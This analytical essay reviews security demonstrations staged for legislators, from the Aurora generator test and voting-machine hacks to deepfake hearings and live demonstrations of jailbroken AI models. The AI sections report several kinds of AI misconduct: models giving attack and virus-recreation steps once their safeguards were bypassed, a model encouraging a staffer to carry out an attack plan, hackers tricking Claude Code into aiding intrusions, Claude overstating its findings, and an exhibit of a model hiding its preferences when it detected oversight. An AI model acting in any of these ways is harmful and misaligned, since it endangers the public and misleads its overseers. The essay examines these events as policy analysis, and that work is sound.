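Joseph Kelliher, FERC's chairman, told the May 2008 hearing that the law provided no quick way to make companies fix a weakness. NERC could issue an advisory quickly, but companies didn't have to follow it. A mandatory standard could take years, and because the process was public, it would reveal the weakness to attackers before companies had fixed it. Kelliher said Congress had designed the process after blackouts in which trees touched power lines, whereas attackers could read draft regulations and plan around them.

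Kelliher asked for the power to impose temporary mandatory rules whenever a national security or intelligence agency found a threat to the grid, and for permission to keep sensitive details secret. Langevin supported the request.

FERC had approved the first mandatory cybersecurity standards for the grid in January 2008, three months after the video hearing, but Aurora had little to do with them, because NERC had submitted them in August 2006 under a law Congress passed in 2005. Langevin also thought they would not cover the kind of equipment at issue in Aurora.

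In July 2009, Yvette Clarke, the subcommittee's new chair, said that some utilities had taken years to deal with Aurora and that many had not protected their equipment at all. The new standards applied only to equipment that companies themselves identified as critical. According to a NERC letter that Clarke cited in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Securing the Modern Electric Grid from Physical and Cyber Attacks* (2009), just 29 percent of the companies that owned or ran power plants had identified any. Clarke and the senior members of both parties backed H.R. 2195, a bill to give FERC emergency powers.

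That bill never became law. The House passed a similar one in 2010, but the Senate did not. Congress did not create an emergency power until December 2015, more than eight years after members watched the video. The law, which was mostly about highways, gave the power to the secretary of energy rather than to FERC. The president first has to declare a grid security emergency, and the secretary's orders last 15 days unless renewed. By the time the law passed, Congress had another reason to worry about the grid, because gunmen had fired on a California substation in 2013.

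### Whether the attack ever came

Nobody has publicly confirmed that an attacker has destroyed a generator in this way. Weiss suspects it happened at the Iranshahr power plant in Iran, where a coupling failed in 2009 much as one had in the Idaho test, according to Control Global's *Aurora is being ignored despite attacks and incidents*. But couplings also fail because of bad manufacturing or assembly, so the resemblance is weak evidence of sabotage.

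Later attacks gave more support to the broader warning. The Stuxnet worm, which researchers discovered in 2010, wrecked centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site. In December 2015, less than three weeks after Congress created the emergency power, hackers remotely opened breakers at Ukrainian power companies and cut electricity to about 225,000 customers for several hours. The attack confirmed the Idaho engineers' assumption that outsiders could reach and operate a grid's breakers, although the hackers didn't destroy any generators.

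Causing Aurora-like damage may just be very hard. In 2019 the security company Dragos judged that doing so by directly manipulating equipment was "either extremely difficult, or outright impossible", but Control Global's *Not all cyberattacks are malware incidents* disputes this. The lack of a confirmed attack is consistent with Dragos's view, but it could also mean that the fixes worked or that attackers found easier ways to cause trouble.

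### Olives, ballots, pumps and cars

Four decades earlier, in February 1965, a San Francisco private detective named Hal Lipset testified to a Senate subcommittee investigating electronic eavesdropping. He had hidden a microphone in a bouquet of roses in the hearing room, and he played the senators what it had picked up. He also showed them a fake martini olive with a transmitter inside and a toothpick for an antenna.

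The bug in the roses was much better evidence than the one in the olive, which got the headlines. It worked in a real room, and people who had come to discuss bugs did not notice it. The harm was also already happening, since private detectives and government agents were eavesdropping on people. In 1968, Congress banned most private bugging and wiretapping and restricted the sale of devices made mainly for secret listening. Lipset deserves only part of the credit, because the Supreme Court had limited police eavesdropping the year before and many legislators wanted clear rules for wiretapping organized crime.

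In 1998 the L0pht hackers told senators that they could take down the internet, but they did not demonstrate it. In 2006 Edward Felten and two Princeton colleagues demonstrated an attack on a Diebold voting machine. With about a minute alone with the machine, they could install software that moved votes from one candidate to another and could spread to other machines on memory cards. Diebold objected that the machine ran outdated software and that the researchers had ignored the seals and procedures that protect real machines. That is a fair point about how easy the attack would be on election day, but it is weaker if the attacker is a dishonest election worker.

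Felten testified to a House committee that September. The next year, the same committee approved a bill to require paper records of votes, but the full House never voted on it. Many states moved to paper ballots anyway. There is no publicly confirmed case of anyone using this attack to change the result of a US election.

Legislation on medical devices took even longer. At a security conference in August 2011, Jay Radcliffe, a researcher with diabetes, described how to take control of an insulin pump by radio, after trying it on the pump Radcliffe used. Two members of Congress asked the GAO to look into the risk, and in 2012 the GAO recommended that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) pay more attention to deliberate attacks. When the FDA warned patients about hackable Medtronic pumps in 2019, it knew of no one who had been hurt by an attack. Congress did not require makers of connected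 medical devices to submit cybersecurity plans until December 2022.

Fiat Chrysler moved faster after a demonstration in July 2015. Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek cut a Jeep's power on a highway from miles away, while a journalist who had agreed to the experiment was driving. Two senators introduced a car cybersecurity bill the day the journalist's story came out. The bill never passed, but the company recalled 1.4 million vehicles within three days. The demonstration had exposed a specific flaw, which the company was already working to repair.

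### Demonstrations that misled

The Idaho engineers left out a safeguard, but the damage to their generator was real. Other presenters have controlled the result. In October 2018, a humanoid robot named Pepper gave pre-programmed answers to questions from the education committee of the UK House of Commons, in an inquiry into how automation would change work. Pepper would have performed the same way whether or not it understood the questions, so its performance was no evidence either way about whether it did.

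A more serious case involved a test of missile defense. In June 1984, after three failures, a US Army interceptor hit a dummy warhead high above the Pacific. In 1993, former officials alleged in the press that the Army had rigged the test to fool the Soviet Union and had also fooled Congress. The GAO investigated and reported in 1994 that a deception plan had existed. Under the plan, if an interceptor passed close to the target without hitting it, an explosive charge on the target would go off and make the miss look like a hit.

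According to the records, the Army had dropped this plan before the successful test, so the interceptor did hit its target. But the Army had heated the target and turned it side-on, which made it easier for the interceptor's sensor to find. A legislator who saw only the collision could not have told how much these changes helped. Auditors with access to the records worked that out ten years later.

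### How the cases turned out

The table can't show how often a demonstration produces a law, because it lists famous cases and people may have forgotten many demonstrations that led nowhere. The quickest repairs, at the nuclear plants and Fiat Chrysler, came from companies and regulators that already had the means to act, while a new statute took at least three years.

| Demonstration | What it showed | What the legislature did | Time to that action | Did the harm follow? |
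|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipset's hidden microphones, 1965 | A bug recording senators in their own hearing room | Congress banned most private bugging | 3 years | It was already happening |
| Missile-defense test, 1984 | An interceptor hitting a heated, side-on target | Congress's auditors examined the deception claims | 10 years to their report | Not applicable: the test showed a defense |
| Felten's voting-machine attack, 2006 | Software that moved votes between candidates | A House bill for paper records died | No federal law resulted | No publicly confirmed case |
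| Aurora, 2007 | Badly timed switching wrecking a generator | Congress gave the energy secretary emergency powers | 8 years | No confirmed copy, but hackers opened breakers in Ukraine in 2015 |
| Radcliffe's insulin pump, 2011 | Control of a pump by radio | Congress required cybersecurity plans for new devices | 11 years | No publicly confirmed case |
| Jeep hack, 2015 | Hackers cutting a moving car's power remotely | Senators introduced a bill that failed | Same day for the bill; no law | No publicly confirmed case |
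| Pepper, 2018 | A robot reciting prepared answers | A Commons committee took it as part of an inquiry | Same day | Not applicable: it showed no specific danger |

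## Deepfakes shown to lawmakers, and the harm that came

A *deepfake* is a video, audio recording or image in which AI makes a real person appear to say or do something that never happened. Lawmakers began worrying about deepfakes in 2018, long enough ago to compare the early warnings with what followed. The warnings were mostly about elections, but most of the known victims have been women and girls whose faces appear in deepfake pornography.

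### The hearing of June 2019

The word "deepfake" comes from a Reddit user who, in late 2017, posted pornographic videos with actresses' faces swapped in. The best-known examples of 2018, though, showed politicians. That April, BuzzFeed and the comedian Jordan Peele released a video in which Barack Obama seemed to insult Donald Trump, with Peele supplying the voice. A Belgian political party released a fake video of Trump the next month. In September, Representative Adam Schiff and two colleagues asked the director of national intelligence to report on how foreign governments might use such forgeries.

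In June 2019, Schiff, by then chair of the House Intelligence Committee, held what Congressman Himes's office (2019) called the first hearing of its kind. According to the transcript, *National Security Challenges of Artificial Intelligence, Manipulated Media, and "Deepfakes"* (House Intelligence Committee, 2019), he showed four examples and said that even these were not the state of the art. In the first, a journalist used a clone of his own voice to tell his mother he had a virus. The second showed people controlling the head movements of a face on video. The third put Senator Elizabeth Warren's face on the comedian Kate McKinnon, who, Schiff admitted, already looks a lot like Warren. The fourth was a set of four portraits. Schiff asked whether anyone could pick out the real ones, then said that all four were fake.

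The phone call was the best evidence because it tested the technology on someone who knew the real voice. It suggested a risk of telephone fraud, which nobody at the hearing discussed afterward. Schiff was thinking about the next election. Earlier that month, according to CNN, he had said that the "most severe escalation" by Russia might be a fake video of a candidate. At the hearing he imagined a candidate appearing to take a bribe. Clint Watts, who studied online influence campaigns, worried about a fake video of voting systems breaking down on election day.

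Members already had an example of political deception made without AI. Weeks earlier, someone had slowed down footage of Speaker Nancy Pelosi so that she seemed drunk, and the video drew millions of views in 48 hours. Schiff treated it as a preview of what deepfakes could do. It was also evidence that simple editing was already effective, so AI might add less than members feared.

Danielle Citron, a law professor, gave the most detailed account of harm that had already happened. In April 2018, someone put the face of Rana Ayyub, an Indian investigative journalist, into a sex video. It spread to millions of phones, along with rape threats and Ayyub's home address. Ayyub couldn't work and stayed off online platforms for several months. Citron expected women and minorities to suffer such abuse increasingly often.

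Of the 14 members who asked questions, only Mike Quigley and Denny Heck addressed sexual deepfakes. Quigley asked what individual victims could do. Heck established that if the same thing happened in the United States, whoever made the first video would probably not face prosecution. The committee oversees intelligence agencies and spends its time on foreign adversaries, which partly explains the lack of interest.

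Congress's first deepfake provisions, in the defense law of December 2019, matched the committee's concerns by ordering a report on foreign use of deepfakes and creating a prize for detecting them. Yvette Clarke, who had pushed for emergency powers over the power grid a decade earlier, had introduced a bill the day before the hearing to make creators label their deepfakes. At the hearing, Heck asked how the United States could enforce labeling on a foreigner, and Citron conceded that it couldn't. Clarke's bill died, as did two later versions. No deepfake is known to have affected the 2020 election.

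### A senator's cloned voice

On May 16, 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal opened a hearing on AI with a recorded speech about technology outpacing regulation, reproduced in Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023). ChatGPT had written the speech, and software trained on Blumenthal's Senate speeches had produced the voice, according to Fortune (2023). Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Writes US Senator's Opening Statement for AI Hearing* (2023) reported that people in the room chuckled. Blumenthal then asked what would have happened if the voice had endorsed Ukraine's surrender.

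This was good evidence that such fakes were easy to make, because any politician leaves hours of public speech to train a model on, but it wasn't evidence about whether a fake would change anyone's vote. Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, also raised the danger to elections that day, according to his office's *Hawley Co-Chairs A.I. Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing* (2023).

Eight months later, thousands of New Hampshire voters got a robocall in which a clone of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the Democratic primary. A political consultant had commissioned it for $150. Biden won easily as a write-in candidate. Eighteen days after the calls, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that its existing restrictions on robocalls covered AI voices. It later fined the consultant $6 million, although a jury acquitted him of criminal charges.

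At the subcommittee's next hearing, Blumenthal reminded his colleagues of the cloned voice, according to his office's *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Remarks at Senate Hearing on Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. In September 2023, he and Hawley published a framework for licensing developers of advanced AI. Blumenthal hoped to present legislation by the end of that year, according to his office's *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Statement at Hearing on Legislating Artificial Intelligence*. The framework has not become law.

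### Legislators who made their own

David Pocock, an independent Australian senator, posted two fake videos on social media in 2024. The videos showed the prime minister and the opposition leader agreeing to ban gambling advertising, according to AAP's *Senator renews calls for AI ban in election campaigning*. Pocock wanted Parliament to ban generative AI from election campaigns, but the videos also publicized a gambling policy he supported.

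A Senate inquiry was looking at the same problem, but some of its members complained that its interim report offered no "urgent remedies", according to SBS's *Why you could see deepfake ads*. The government considered voluntary labels instead, and Australia had no national ban when it voted in May 2025. That November, Pocock introduced a bill about deepfakes more generally, discussed in The New Daily's *David Pocock versus artificial intelligence* (2025), but it appears not to have passed. Transmitting sexually explicit deepfakes is a federal offense in Australia, with a maximum of six years in prison, according to Bailie's *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill* (2026). Parliament passed that law in 2024, the same year Pocock was warning about elections.

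On May 14, 2025, Laura McClure held up a fake nude photograph of herself in New Zealand's parliament. It had taken less than five minutes to make, according to The Independent's *New Zealand MP holds up naked deepfake photo of herself in Parliament*. The Spinoff's *Pornographic deepfakes are ruining lives. What are we doing about it?* describes how she found a website through a quick search and uploaded an ordinary photo.

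McClure's audience had to take much less on trust than Schiff's or Blumenthal's, because the demonstration used a tool that anyone could find, and people were already using such tools on others. Netsafe, the country's online safety organization, saw cases almost daily, although nobody had a national count. Two young women who were victims had approached McClure before there was a bill, according to Dexter in *Deepfake bill gets unanimous support*.

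The publicity brought in many more accounts from victims, but it did not get the bill onto Parliament's agenda. New Zealand picks most bills from individual members by lottery, drawing numbers from a biscuit tin. McClure's bill waited four months and was drawn by chance the day after she promoted it again in a debate, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Getting real about fake images*.

The bill would add AI-made images to the legal definition of an "intimate visual recording". It passed its first reading unanimously in May 2026. McClure told the committee examining it that police rarely pursued such cases because they had to prove intent to cause harm, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Deepfake bill 'first step' in AI regulation* (2026). There had been one successful prosecution that year. In late August the bill was still in committee, and a report was due on November 19, according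 to the New Zealand Parliament's *Deepfake Digital Harm and Exploitation Bill* (2026). An election was due before that, on November 7, and unfinished bills lapse unless the new Parliament revives them.

McClure's photo also appears in a database of AI harms. The OECD's *MP Demonstrates AI-Generated Deepfake Nude Photo in Parliament* (2025) classifies the event as an "AI Incident", partly because the news coverage discussed real victims. Anyone using such a database to count deepfake harms should check how many entries are warnings about deepfakes.

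### What happened to the elections

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, examined 78 election deepfakes from 2024 that the magazine *Wired* had collected. Half were not meant to deceive, and Kapoor and Narayanan judged that people could have made the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. Researchers at Britain's Alan Turing Institute found 27 AI-made items that went viral during the British, French and European Parliament elections that year, but they found no evidence that the items changed a result. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1 percent of the election, political and social misinformation that its fact-checkers rated, though Meta had an interest in reporting a low figure.

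These counts miss private messages and any fake good enough to go unnoticed. Researchers would also probably never detect the effect of a fake that changed one vote in 500, which could still decide a close race. But if deepfakes were as powerful as members feared in 2019, dozens of national elections should have produced at least one clear case.

Slovakia's 2023 election is often cited as one that a deepfake may have changed. Two days before the vote, a fake recording spread in which the leader of a liberal party seemed to discuss rigging it. The party lost by about five points, but nobody has shown that the recording was the reason. In October 2025, a fake news bulletin announced that Catherine Connolly had withdrawn from Ireland's presidential election. She won days later with 63 percent of the vote.

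| Fear at the 2019 hearing | What followed |
|---|---|
| A foreign state fakes a video of a candidate to swing an election | Several attempts, but no election that a deepfake is known to have decided |
| A fake video shows voting going wrong on election day | In 2024, Russian operatives spread a video of someone destroying Pennsylvania ballots, which they had staged without needing a deepfake |
| A fake of a chief executive ruins a company's share offering | No well-known case, but in 2024 thieves used a fake video call to take about $25 million from the engineering firm Arup |
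| Politicians dismiss genuine recordings as fakes | Donald Trump falsely claimed in 2024 that a photo of a Kamala Harris crowd was AI-made |
| Sexual deepfakes drive women offline | Widespread abuse of women and girls |

The "liar's dividend" is Citron's term for the advantage politicians get from dismissing real evidence as fake. Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested for it in experiments with more than 15,000 Americans. False claims of misinformation helped politicians keep support after written reports of a scandal, but did little when the scandal was shown on video. That is somewhat reassuring, although people may trust video less as fakes become more familiar.

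The elections may have been quiet because the warnings worked. Platforms adopted rules against deceptive deepfakes, and OpenAI said ChatGPT refused more than 250,000 requests for images of the main US candidates in the month before the 2024 election. But people who wanted to make political fakes could use other tools that lacked these safeguards, as the makers of sexual deepfakes did.

What people could already do without AI explains more. A campaign that wants to mislead voters can slow down a video, mislabel an old photo or hire an actor, so AI adds little. But a teenager who wants to humiliate a classmate used to need a real nude photo or some skill at editing, and with a "nudify" app needs only an ordinary school portrait. The picture can also be degrading even if everyone knows it is fake.

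### How common the sexual fakes became

Deeptrace, a Dutch company that sold detection tools, counted 14,678 deepfake videos online in 2019, nearly twice as many as the year before. It classed 96 percent as nonconsensual pornography, and on the pornographic sites it studied, everyone depicted was a woman. Videos on dedicated websites are easier to find than fakes in private chats, so the count probably overstated the share of pornography somewhat, but pornographic deepfakes still far outnumbered other kinds.

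Politicians were among the victims, though mostly not in the way Schiff had expected. In 2024 the American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, found sexual deepfakes of 26 members of Congress, 25 of them women.

In a 2025 survey by Thorn, a child-safety organization, about one in 17 young Americans said that someone had made a sexual deepfake of them. UNICEF estimated in 2026 that at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries had been victims within a year. In January 2026, after the chatbot Grok began undressing people in photos on request, the Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that it had produced about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days. All three organizations campaign on the subject, and the Center extrapolated its figure from a sample, but even a tenth as many images would be a very large problem.

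Official figures often don't separate fakes from real images. Britain's Revenge Porn Helpline received 22,275 reports in 2024, up 20.9 percent, according to a speech in Parallel Parliament (2026), but that total covers all intimate-image abuse.

### How the TAKE IT DOWN Act passed

In October 2023, a classmate made fake nude images of Elliston Berry, a 14-year-old in Texas, and spread them on Snapchat. That month Francesca Mani, also 14, learned that boys at her New Jersey high school had done the same to her. Mani's mother testified to a House subcommittee in March 2024. Berry and other victims testified that June at a Texas field hearing of the Senate Commerce Committee, whose senior Republican was Ted Cruz. According to Cruz, Snapchat left Berry's images up for nearly nine months and removed them only after his office intervened.

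Nobody had to estimate whether someone would misuse the technology or whether defenses would fail, because both had happened. Berry's account also showed which defense had failed, and the TAKE IT DOWN Act, sponsored by Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, addressed it directly. The act makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of someone without consent, including AI-made ones, subject to conditions that differ for adults and minors. It also requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request.

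The Senate passed the bill by unanimous consent, without a roll call, in February 2025. The House passed it 409 to 2 in April, under a procedure that limits debate to 40 minutes, and President Trump signed it in May. The floor record therefore shows little about what persuaded members. The committee testimony and the text are more helpful. Both center on intimate images, and the act does not address deepfakes that make a candidate appear to say things they never said.

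Klobuchar's other deepfake bills failed. One would have banned materially deceptive AI-made media about federal candidates, and another would have required disclaimers on AI-made political ads. Both cleared a Senate committee in May 2024, after the fake Biden calls, but a Republican objected when Klobuchar tried to pass them that July.

Victims' accounts were one of several differences between TAKE IT DOWN and the election-deepfake bills. Political speech has stronger constitutional protection, and courts have since blocked some states' election-deepfake laws. The parties also disagreed about who would benefit from policing campaign speech. TAKE IT DOWN had support from major technology companies and from Melania Trump, who met victims at the Capitol in March 2025. But the victims gave both parties a reason to act that was unrelated to who won elections, and the first lady's campaign also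 relied on their stories.

Testimony about an injury is much weaker evidence of a remedy's side effects than of the injury itself. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, a victims' group where Citron was vice president in 2019, welcomed the criminal ban but warned that people could abuse the removal rule to take down lawful material. Trump told Congress in March 2025 that he would use the law himself, saying that nobody got treated worse online. Platforms had until May 2026 to set up their removal systems, so it is too early to judge how often people abuse the rule.

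Other legislatures have gone further. England and Wales made it a crime to create an intimate image of someone without consent, even if nobody shares it, according to Bailie. Minnesota's House has passed a ban on nudification technology, according to Session Daily's *Ban on nudification technology passes House by wide margin*. In June 2026 the US Senate Judiciary Committee advanced a bill that would make platforms remove any unlicensed deepfake of a person, Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) reports.

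### Misdirection or useful attention

The case that the early demonstrations misdirected Congress is fairly strong. Citron described the harm that came in her 2019 testimony, and Heck learned that the law barely covered it, but Congress then legislated about foreign powers. It did not create a federal crime to cover the harm until six years after that testimony. Virginia had extended its ban on nonconsensual intimate images to deepfakes before Schiff's hearing, so lawmakers did not need to wait for more evidence.

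However, deepfake clips can explain only part of the delay. Congress had also failed for years to criminalize posting *real* intimate images, and no demonstration had distracted it from that problem.

It is harder to show that the early attention later helped the right cause. Schiff's hearing put Citron's testimony on the record, and members who had heard of deepfakes may have needed less persuading in 2025. But Cruz built the case for his bill on what happened to Berry, not on the clips from 2019. The argument is stronger for New Zealand, where McClure's photo prompted other victims to come forward. Even there, according to ACT's *Deepfake Bill passes first reading*, McClure said the bill existed only because young people and their families had spoken up.

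At the 2019 hearing, Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, urged the government to measure how fast the technology was improving. A count of what people were already using it for would have helped the committee more. Deeptrace published one within four months, based mostly on public websites.

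## Live demonstrations of dangerous AI uses

A deepfake is easy to demonstrate because one that fools its audience has already done most of what a malicious one would do. Since 2024, presenters have also shown lawmakers AI models planning a bombing, explaining how to make a virus and breaking into a bank. These demonstrations produce advice or code on a screen, and many more steps would have to follow before anyone got hurt.

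### From cloned voices to viruses

CivAI, a nonprofit that two software engineers founded in 2023, has worked with both kinds. Its co-founder Lucas Hansen testified to a Texas House committee on April 29, 2024. The Texas Legislature's *Witness List* (2024) shows him as the only witness under the heading "Dangers Presented by Artificial Intelligence." The committee already knew that voices were easy to clone. Like Blumenthal the year before, it opened its hearing with AI copies of its members' voices.

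The Texas House Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence & Emerging Technologies' *Interim Report to the Eighty-Ninth Texas Legislature* (2024) summarized the testimony and recommendations of Hansen and 11 other witnesses, with a caution that including a recommendation did not mean endorsing it. The committee's chair, Giovanni Capriglione, wrote an AI law that Texas passed the next year, but the number of witnesses makes it hard to trace any of the law to Hansen.

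In May 2025, CivAI showed legislative staff in Sacramento phishing emails, compromising deepfakes and fake news stories, including one about polling places closing because of threats. CivAI used public tools and information from sites like LinkedIn. Josh Lowenthal, a state assembly member, had let CivAI copy his voice and face. He found the copies "strikingly accurate", according to Pluribus News' *AI safety nonprofit demos dangers for lawmakers*.

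This covered many of the steps between a demonstration and actual harm. Anyone could get the tools and the raw material, and criminals were already using AI to stage fake kidnappings. But nobody measured how many people the fakes would fool, and Lowenthal was a poor test subject because he knew to expect them.

CivAI's biology demonstrations left much more unproven. In August 2025, Hansen showed a reporter a jailbroken version of Anthropic's AI model Claude that took a few seconds to produce 13 steps for recreating a virus. Hansen conceded that many difficult steps would remain, including getting laboratory equipment and rare materials (Gross, 2025, *AI is making it easier for bad actors to create biosecurity threats*).

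By January 2026, CivAI had given about two dozen private demonstrations in Washington to congressional offices, committees and national security officials. Its app bypassed AI models' safeguards and displayed what looked like instructions for making dangerous pathogens, according to TIME's *The AI Safety Demo That Caused Alarm in Washington*. CivAI co-founder Siddharth Hiregowdara told TIME that independent biologists and virologists had judged the steps "by and large correct".

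An expert check is more than most presenters offer, but one wrong step can ruin a laboratory procedure. If each of 13 steps had an independent 95% chance of being right, all 13 would be right only about half the time. Anthropic had run uplift trials on one of the two models TIME saw, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and concluded that it did not reach the company's danger threshold. Google, which made the other model, said it could not verify CivAI's results without reviewing the research.

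CivAI estimates that AI raised the number of people who could recreate a virus like polio from 30,000 in 2022 to 200,000 in 2025. A list of instructions is not enough to support this claim about uplift. The laboratory trial with 153 participants is a reason to doubt it, because it found no significant benefit.

The Washington demonstrations were better evidence on a narrower question, whether AI companies' safeguards worked. Hiregowdara recalls that senior staff in one congressional office were shocked, because an AI company's lobbyists had told them two weeks earlier that safeguards prevented this behavior. One bypassed safeguard refutes such a claim. However, CivAI was using older models, and the companies had strengthened the safeguards on newer ones, so the staff needed to ask the lobbyists which models they had meant.

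### The Rayburn exhibition

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, was more open about wanting legislation. On February 24, 2025, it brought teams from 14 universities to the Rayburn House Office Building. Congressional staff tried AI tools that designed new viruses, faked audio and misrepresented drone deployments, according to the group's *CAIP Showcases Advanced AI Risks to Congress in First-of-its-Kind Tech Exhibition* (2025). The group named only one member of Congress as attending, Bill Foster of Illinois, who had supported the event and so probably didn't need much persuading.

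A team from MIT's AI alignment group had built a system that gathered public details about businesses and then phoned them with a synthetic voice to waste their time. MAIA's *Congressional Exhibition on Advanced AI* describes a plan to play recordings of calls to businesses that had volunteered and, if possible, to make a live call to another willing one. Such calls show that the system can hold a conversation, but not how long an unsuspecting receptionist would stay on the line or whether a phone company would notice and block thousands of calls.

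A legislator could accept everything the student team showed and still reject both of its recommendations. The team proposed mandatory watermarks for synthetic voices, but a criminal could avoid these by using software that doesn't add them. Its second exhibit, about a model that hid its preferences when it detected oversight, came with a far broader proposal that developers should have to demonstrate safety before they start development.

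The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) was confident that the exhibition would help motivate Congress to pass legislation, but no known bill resulted. In an appeal for donations, CAIP wrote that it had seen demonstrations change people's minds and that congressional offices were asking for its advice. Both claims may be true, but CAIP had a financial incentive to believe them.

### A simulated attack and a real one

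In July 2025, Anthropic gave House members a more informative demonstration, mostly because the presenter explained what the model couldn't do. Kevin Troy, from the company's red team, showed an AI model attacking a replica of Equifax's network. Hackers had stolen data on about 147 million people from Equifax, a credit-reporting company, in 2017. Anthropic built the replica with researchers at Carnegie Mellon University.

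These details come from Citizen Portal's *Anthropic shows simulated Equifax-style cyberattack to illustrate AI dual‑use risks* (2025), a machine-written summary that places the session at a bipartisan roundtable of the House Oversight Committee on July 23. The summary should be read with some caution because it names the chair as "Chairwoman Hayes", and nobody called Hayes chaired any of that committee's panels. Nancy Mace may have been presiding, since a hearing record lists her as chairwoman of the Oversight Committee's Subcommittee on Cybersecurity, Information Technology, and Government Innovation.

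According to the summary, Troy said that Claude could not carry out the attack "out of the box". It needed a toolkit that had taken a lot of research to build and that the public could not easily use. When Representative Eli Crane asked how long the attack took, Troy answered that the video was sped up, but the real run lasted well under an hour and cost about ten cents. That figure covers only running the model and leaves out the toolkit, which is the expensive part for an attacker starting from nothing.

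The human hackers who breached Equifax in 2017 spent about 76 days inside its network, so the simulation suggests that AI could make this kind of theft much faster. But those hackers weren't trying to be fast, and anyone who recreates a network that has already been breached knows there is a way in.

The simulation could not show whether real attackers would build such tools, get Claude to cooperate and find victims, but within two months some had done so. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its coding tool, Claude Code, against about 30 organizations. They had tricked Claude into treating the attacks as defensive work for legitimate companies. Logan Graham, the head of Anthropic's red team, told a House hearing that AI could take over upward of 80 to 90 percent of the human work, according to IAPP's *US House subcommittees explore cybersecurity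 implications of AI, quantum computing*.

People did try it, the safeguards failed and, by Anthropic's account, a small number of the attacks succeeded. Troy's caveat was also correct, since these hackers had built their own tools around the model. But the real campaign was messier than the video. Anthropic reported that Claude sometimes overstated its findings or claimed to have stolen passwords that did not work. Anthropic could detect the campaign because the hackers were using Claude through the company's servers.

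Most of what the public knows about the campaign comes from Anthropic, and some security researchers complained that its report lacked technical details they could check. Congress, however, was able to question the company in public. Less than two weeks after the disclosure, Garbarino, Ogles and Brecheen (2025), who chaired the Homeland Security Committee and two of its subcommittees, asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to testify (Axios, *Anthropic CEO called to testify on Chinese AI cyberattack*, 2025). Graham appeared at the hearing that December. The July roundtable had not led to a comparable hearing.

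### Members at the keyboard

At the Homeland Security Committee's session on April 22, 2026, members typed their own questions, and Garbarino asked how to kidnap a colleague. Presenters can't script replies to questions they haven't seen, so this format avoids the problem with Pepper the robot. It also makes it harder to show only the best of many attempts, although the presenters still chose the models.

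The presenters, from the federally funded counterterrorism center NCITE, compared two models that users had asked to plan an attack on Washington's celebration of the country's 250th anniversary. Nickel reported that the model with safeguards refused, while the abliterated one gave step-by-step instructions.

The demonstration fairly tests what the safeguards do, but not whether the instructions would work or whether a search engine would have found them anyway. Nickel's article and NCITE's account (2026) both describe members' questions and the models' detailed answers, but neither mentions an expert grading those answers or anyone entering the same questions into a search engine.

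The lack of a comparison with public information matters a lot for the most frightening answers. Representative Gabe Evans said after the session that jailbroken models would answer even a question about how to make a nuclear bomb. General explanations of nuclear weapons have been public for decades, and the main obstacle to building one is getting the enriched uranium or plutonium. A model that explains the principle may therefore save its user only a few minutes of reading.

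Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed a tool for removing safeguards from AI models, argues that AI is just a way of retrieving information, like a search engine, according to NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*. Researchers can test this objection. *Guardrails Under Test* (2026) reports that about a third of the answers in its benchmark gave meaningful help beyond ordinary searches, but also that removing safeguards can make a model less capable.

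The session was much stronger evidence that malicious people could get these models. Andy Ogles, who chairs the cybersecurity subcommittee, was struck by how much of the material was "readily off-the-shelf". NPR found more than 6,000 abliterated models on one popular hosting site, up from about 600 in 2024. People can run them on their own computers, where no company sees what they ask.

Ogles also said the software was on "kind of the black market", and NPR corrected him, noting that people download it from mainstream sites. The difference could matter for a bill because police can try to shut down a black market, but restricting a mainstream site would also affect researchers and businesses that use it legitimately.

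These models attract terrorists because they are private, which also makes it hard to find out how many terrorists use them. NPR cites one person in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have researched explosives with an "uncensored" AI. The claim suggests someone is interested, but an anonymous boast is weak evidence of a plot.

NCITE returned on September 1, 2026, with seven laptop stations in the committee's hearing room. According to NCITE (2026), the first session, in April, had shocked lawmakers so much that they wanted all of Congress to see the models. NCITE describes that session as one for the committee's 33 members, but Politico had reported that it was open to the entire House.

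One congressional staffer got a plan for a terrorist attack from the model and then asked whether to go through with it. The model said yes, which the staffer called "a real wake-up call." The answer was not very surprising, because a model that has lost its ability to refuse will agree to most things. But a search engine doesn't offer such encouragement, and Samuel Hunter, who helps lead the project, worries that it could push an isolated person further toward violence. One reply can't show how often that would happen, but the question deserves a proper study.

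The April session, like McClure's photo before it, has entered the OECD's database of AI harms. The OECD's *US Lawmakers Alarmed by AI Models Generating Terrorist Instructions* (2026) lists the demonstration itself as an incident or hazard.

### One demonstration, several policies

On May 13, 2026, three weeks after the demonstration of jailbroken models, Anthropic showed Mythos to the same committee. Accounts of what members saw differ. Representative Lou Correa said the presenters used Mythos to show "how to break into my bank account" and that they "would be able to" steal from it (Nickel and Miller, *New era of cyber threats*, 2026). Garbarino later recalled that they told the model to find a flaw in a bank and empty accounts. "And it then went and did it," he said, adding that the model could also fix the flaw, and did (House Homeland Security Committee, *We Need to Be Able to Defend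 At Computer Speed*, 2026). A committee aide mentioned only that Mythos could identify and reason through software vulnerabilities.

The bank was presumably a simulation. Without a public recording, outsiders can't tell whether the members watched the AI only find a flaw or also use it to take money, which would be a much stronger result. Criminals couldn't get Mythos at the time because Anthropic had given it only to a small group of researchers, agencies and companies. Garbarino worried about how long that would last, and said China might be only six to 12 months behind.

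The aide concluded that federal agencies needed access to such models to find and patch flaws before enemies exploited them, Government Executive reported. Garbarino wanted CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, to run Mythos on its networks. James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, wanted state and local governments and the owners of critical infrastructure to have advanced models too. The discussion also covered safeguards for future models and keeping advanced chips out of China.

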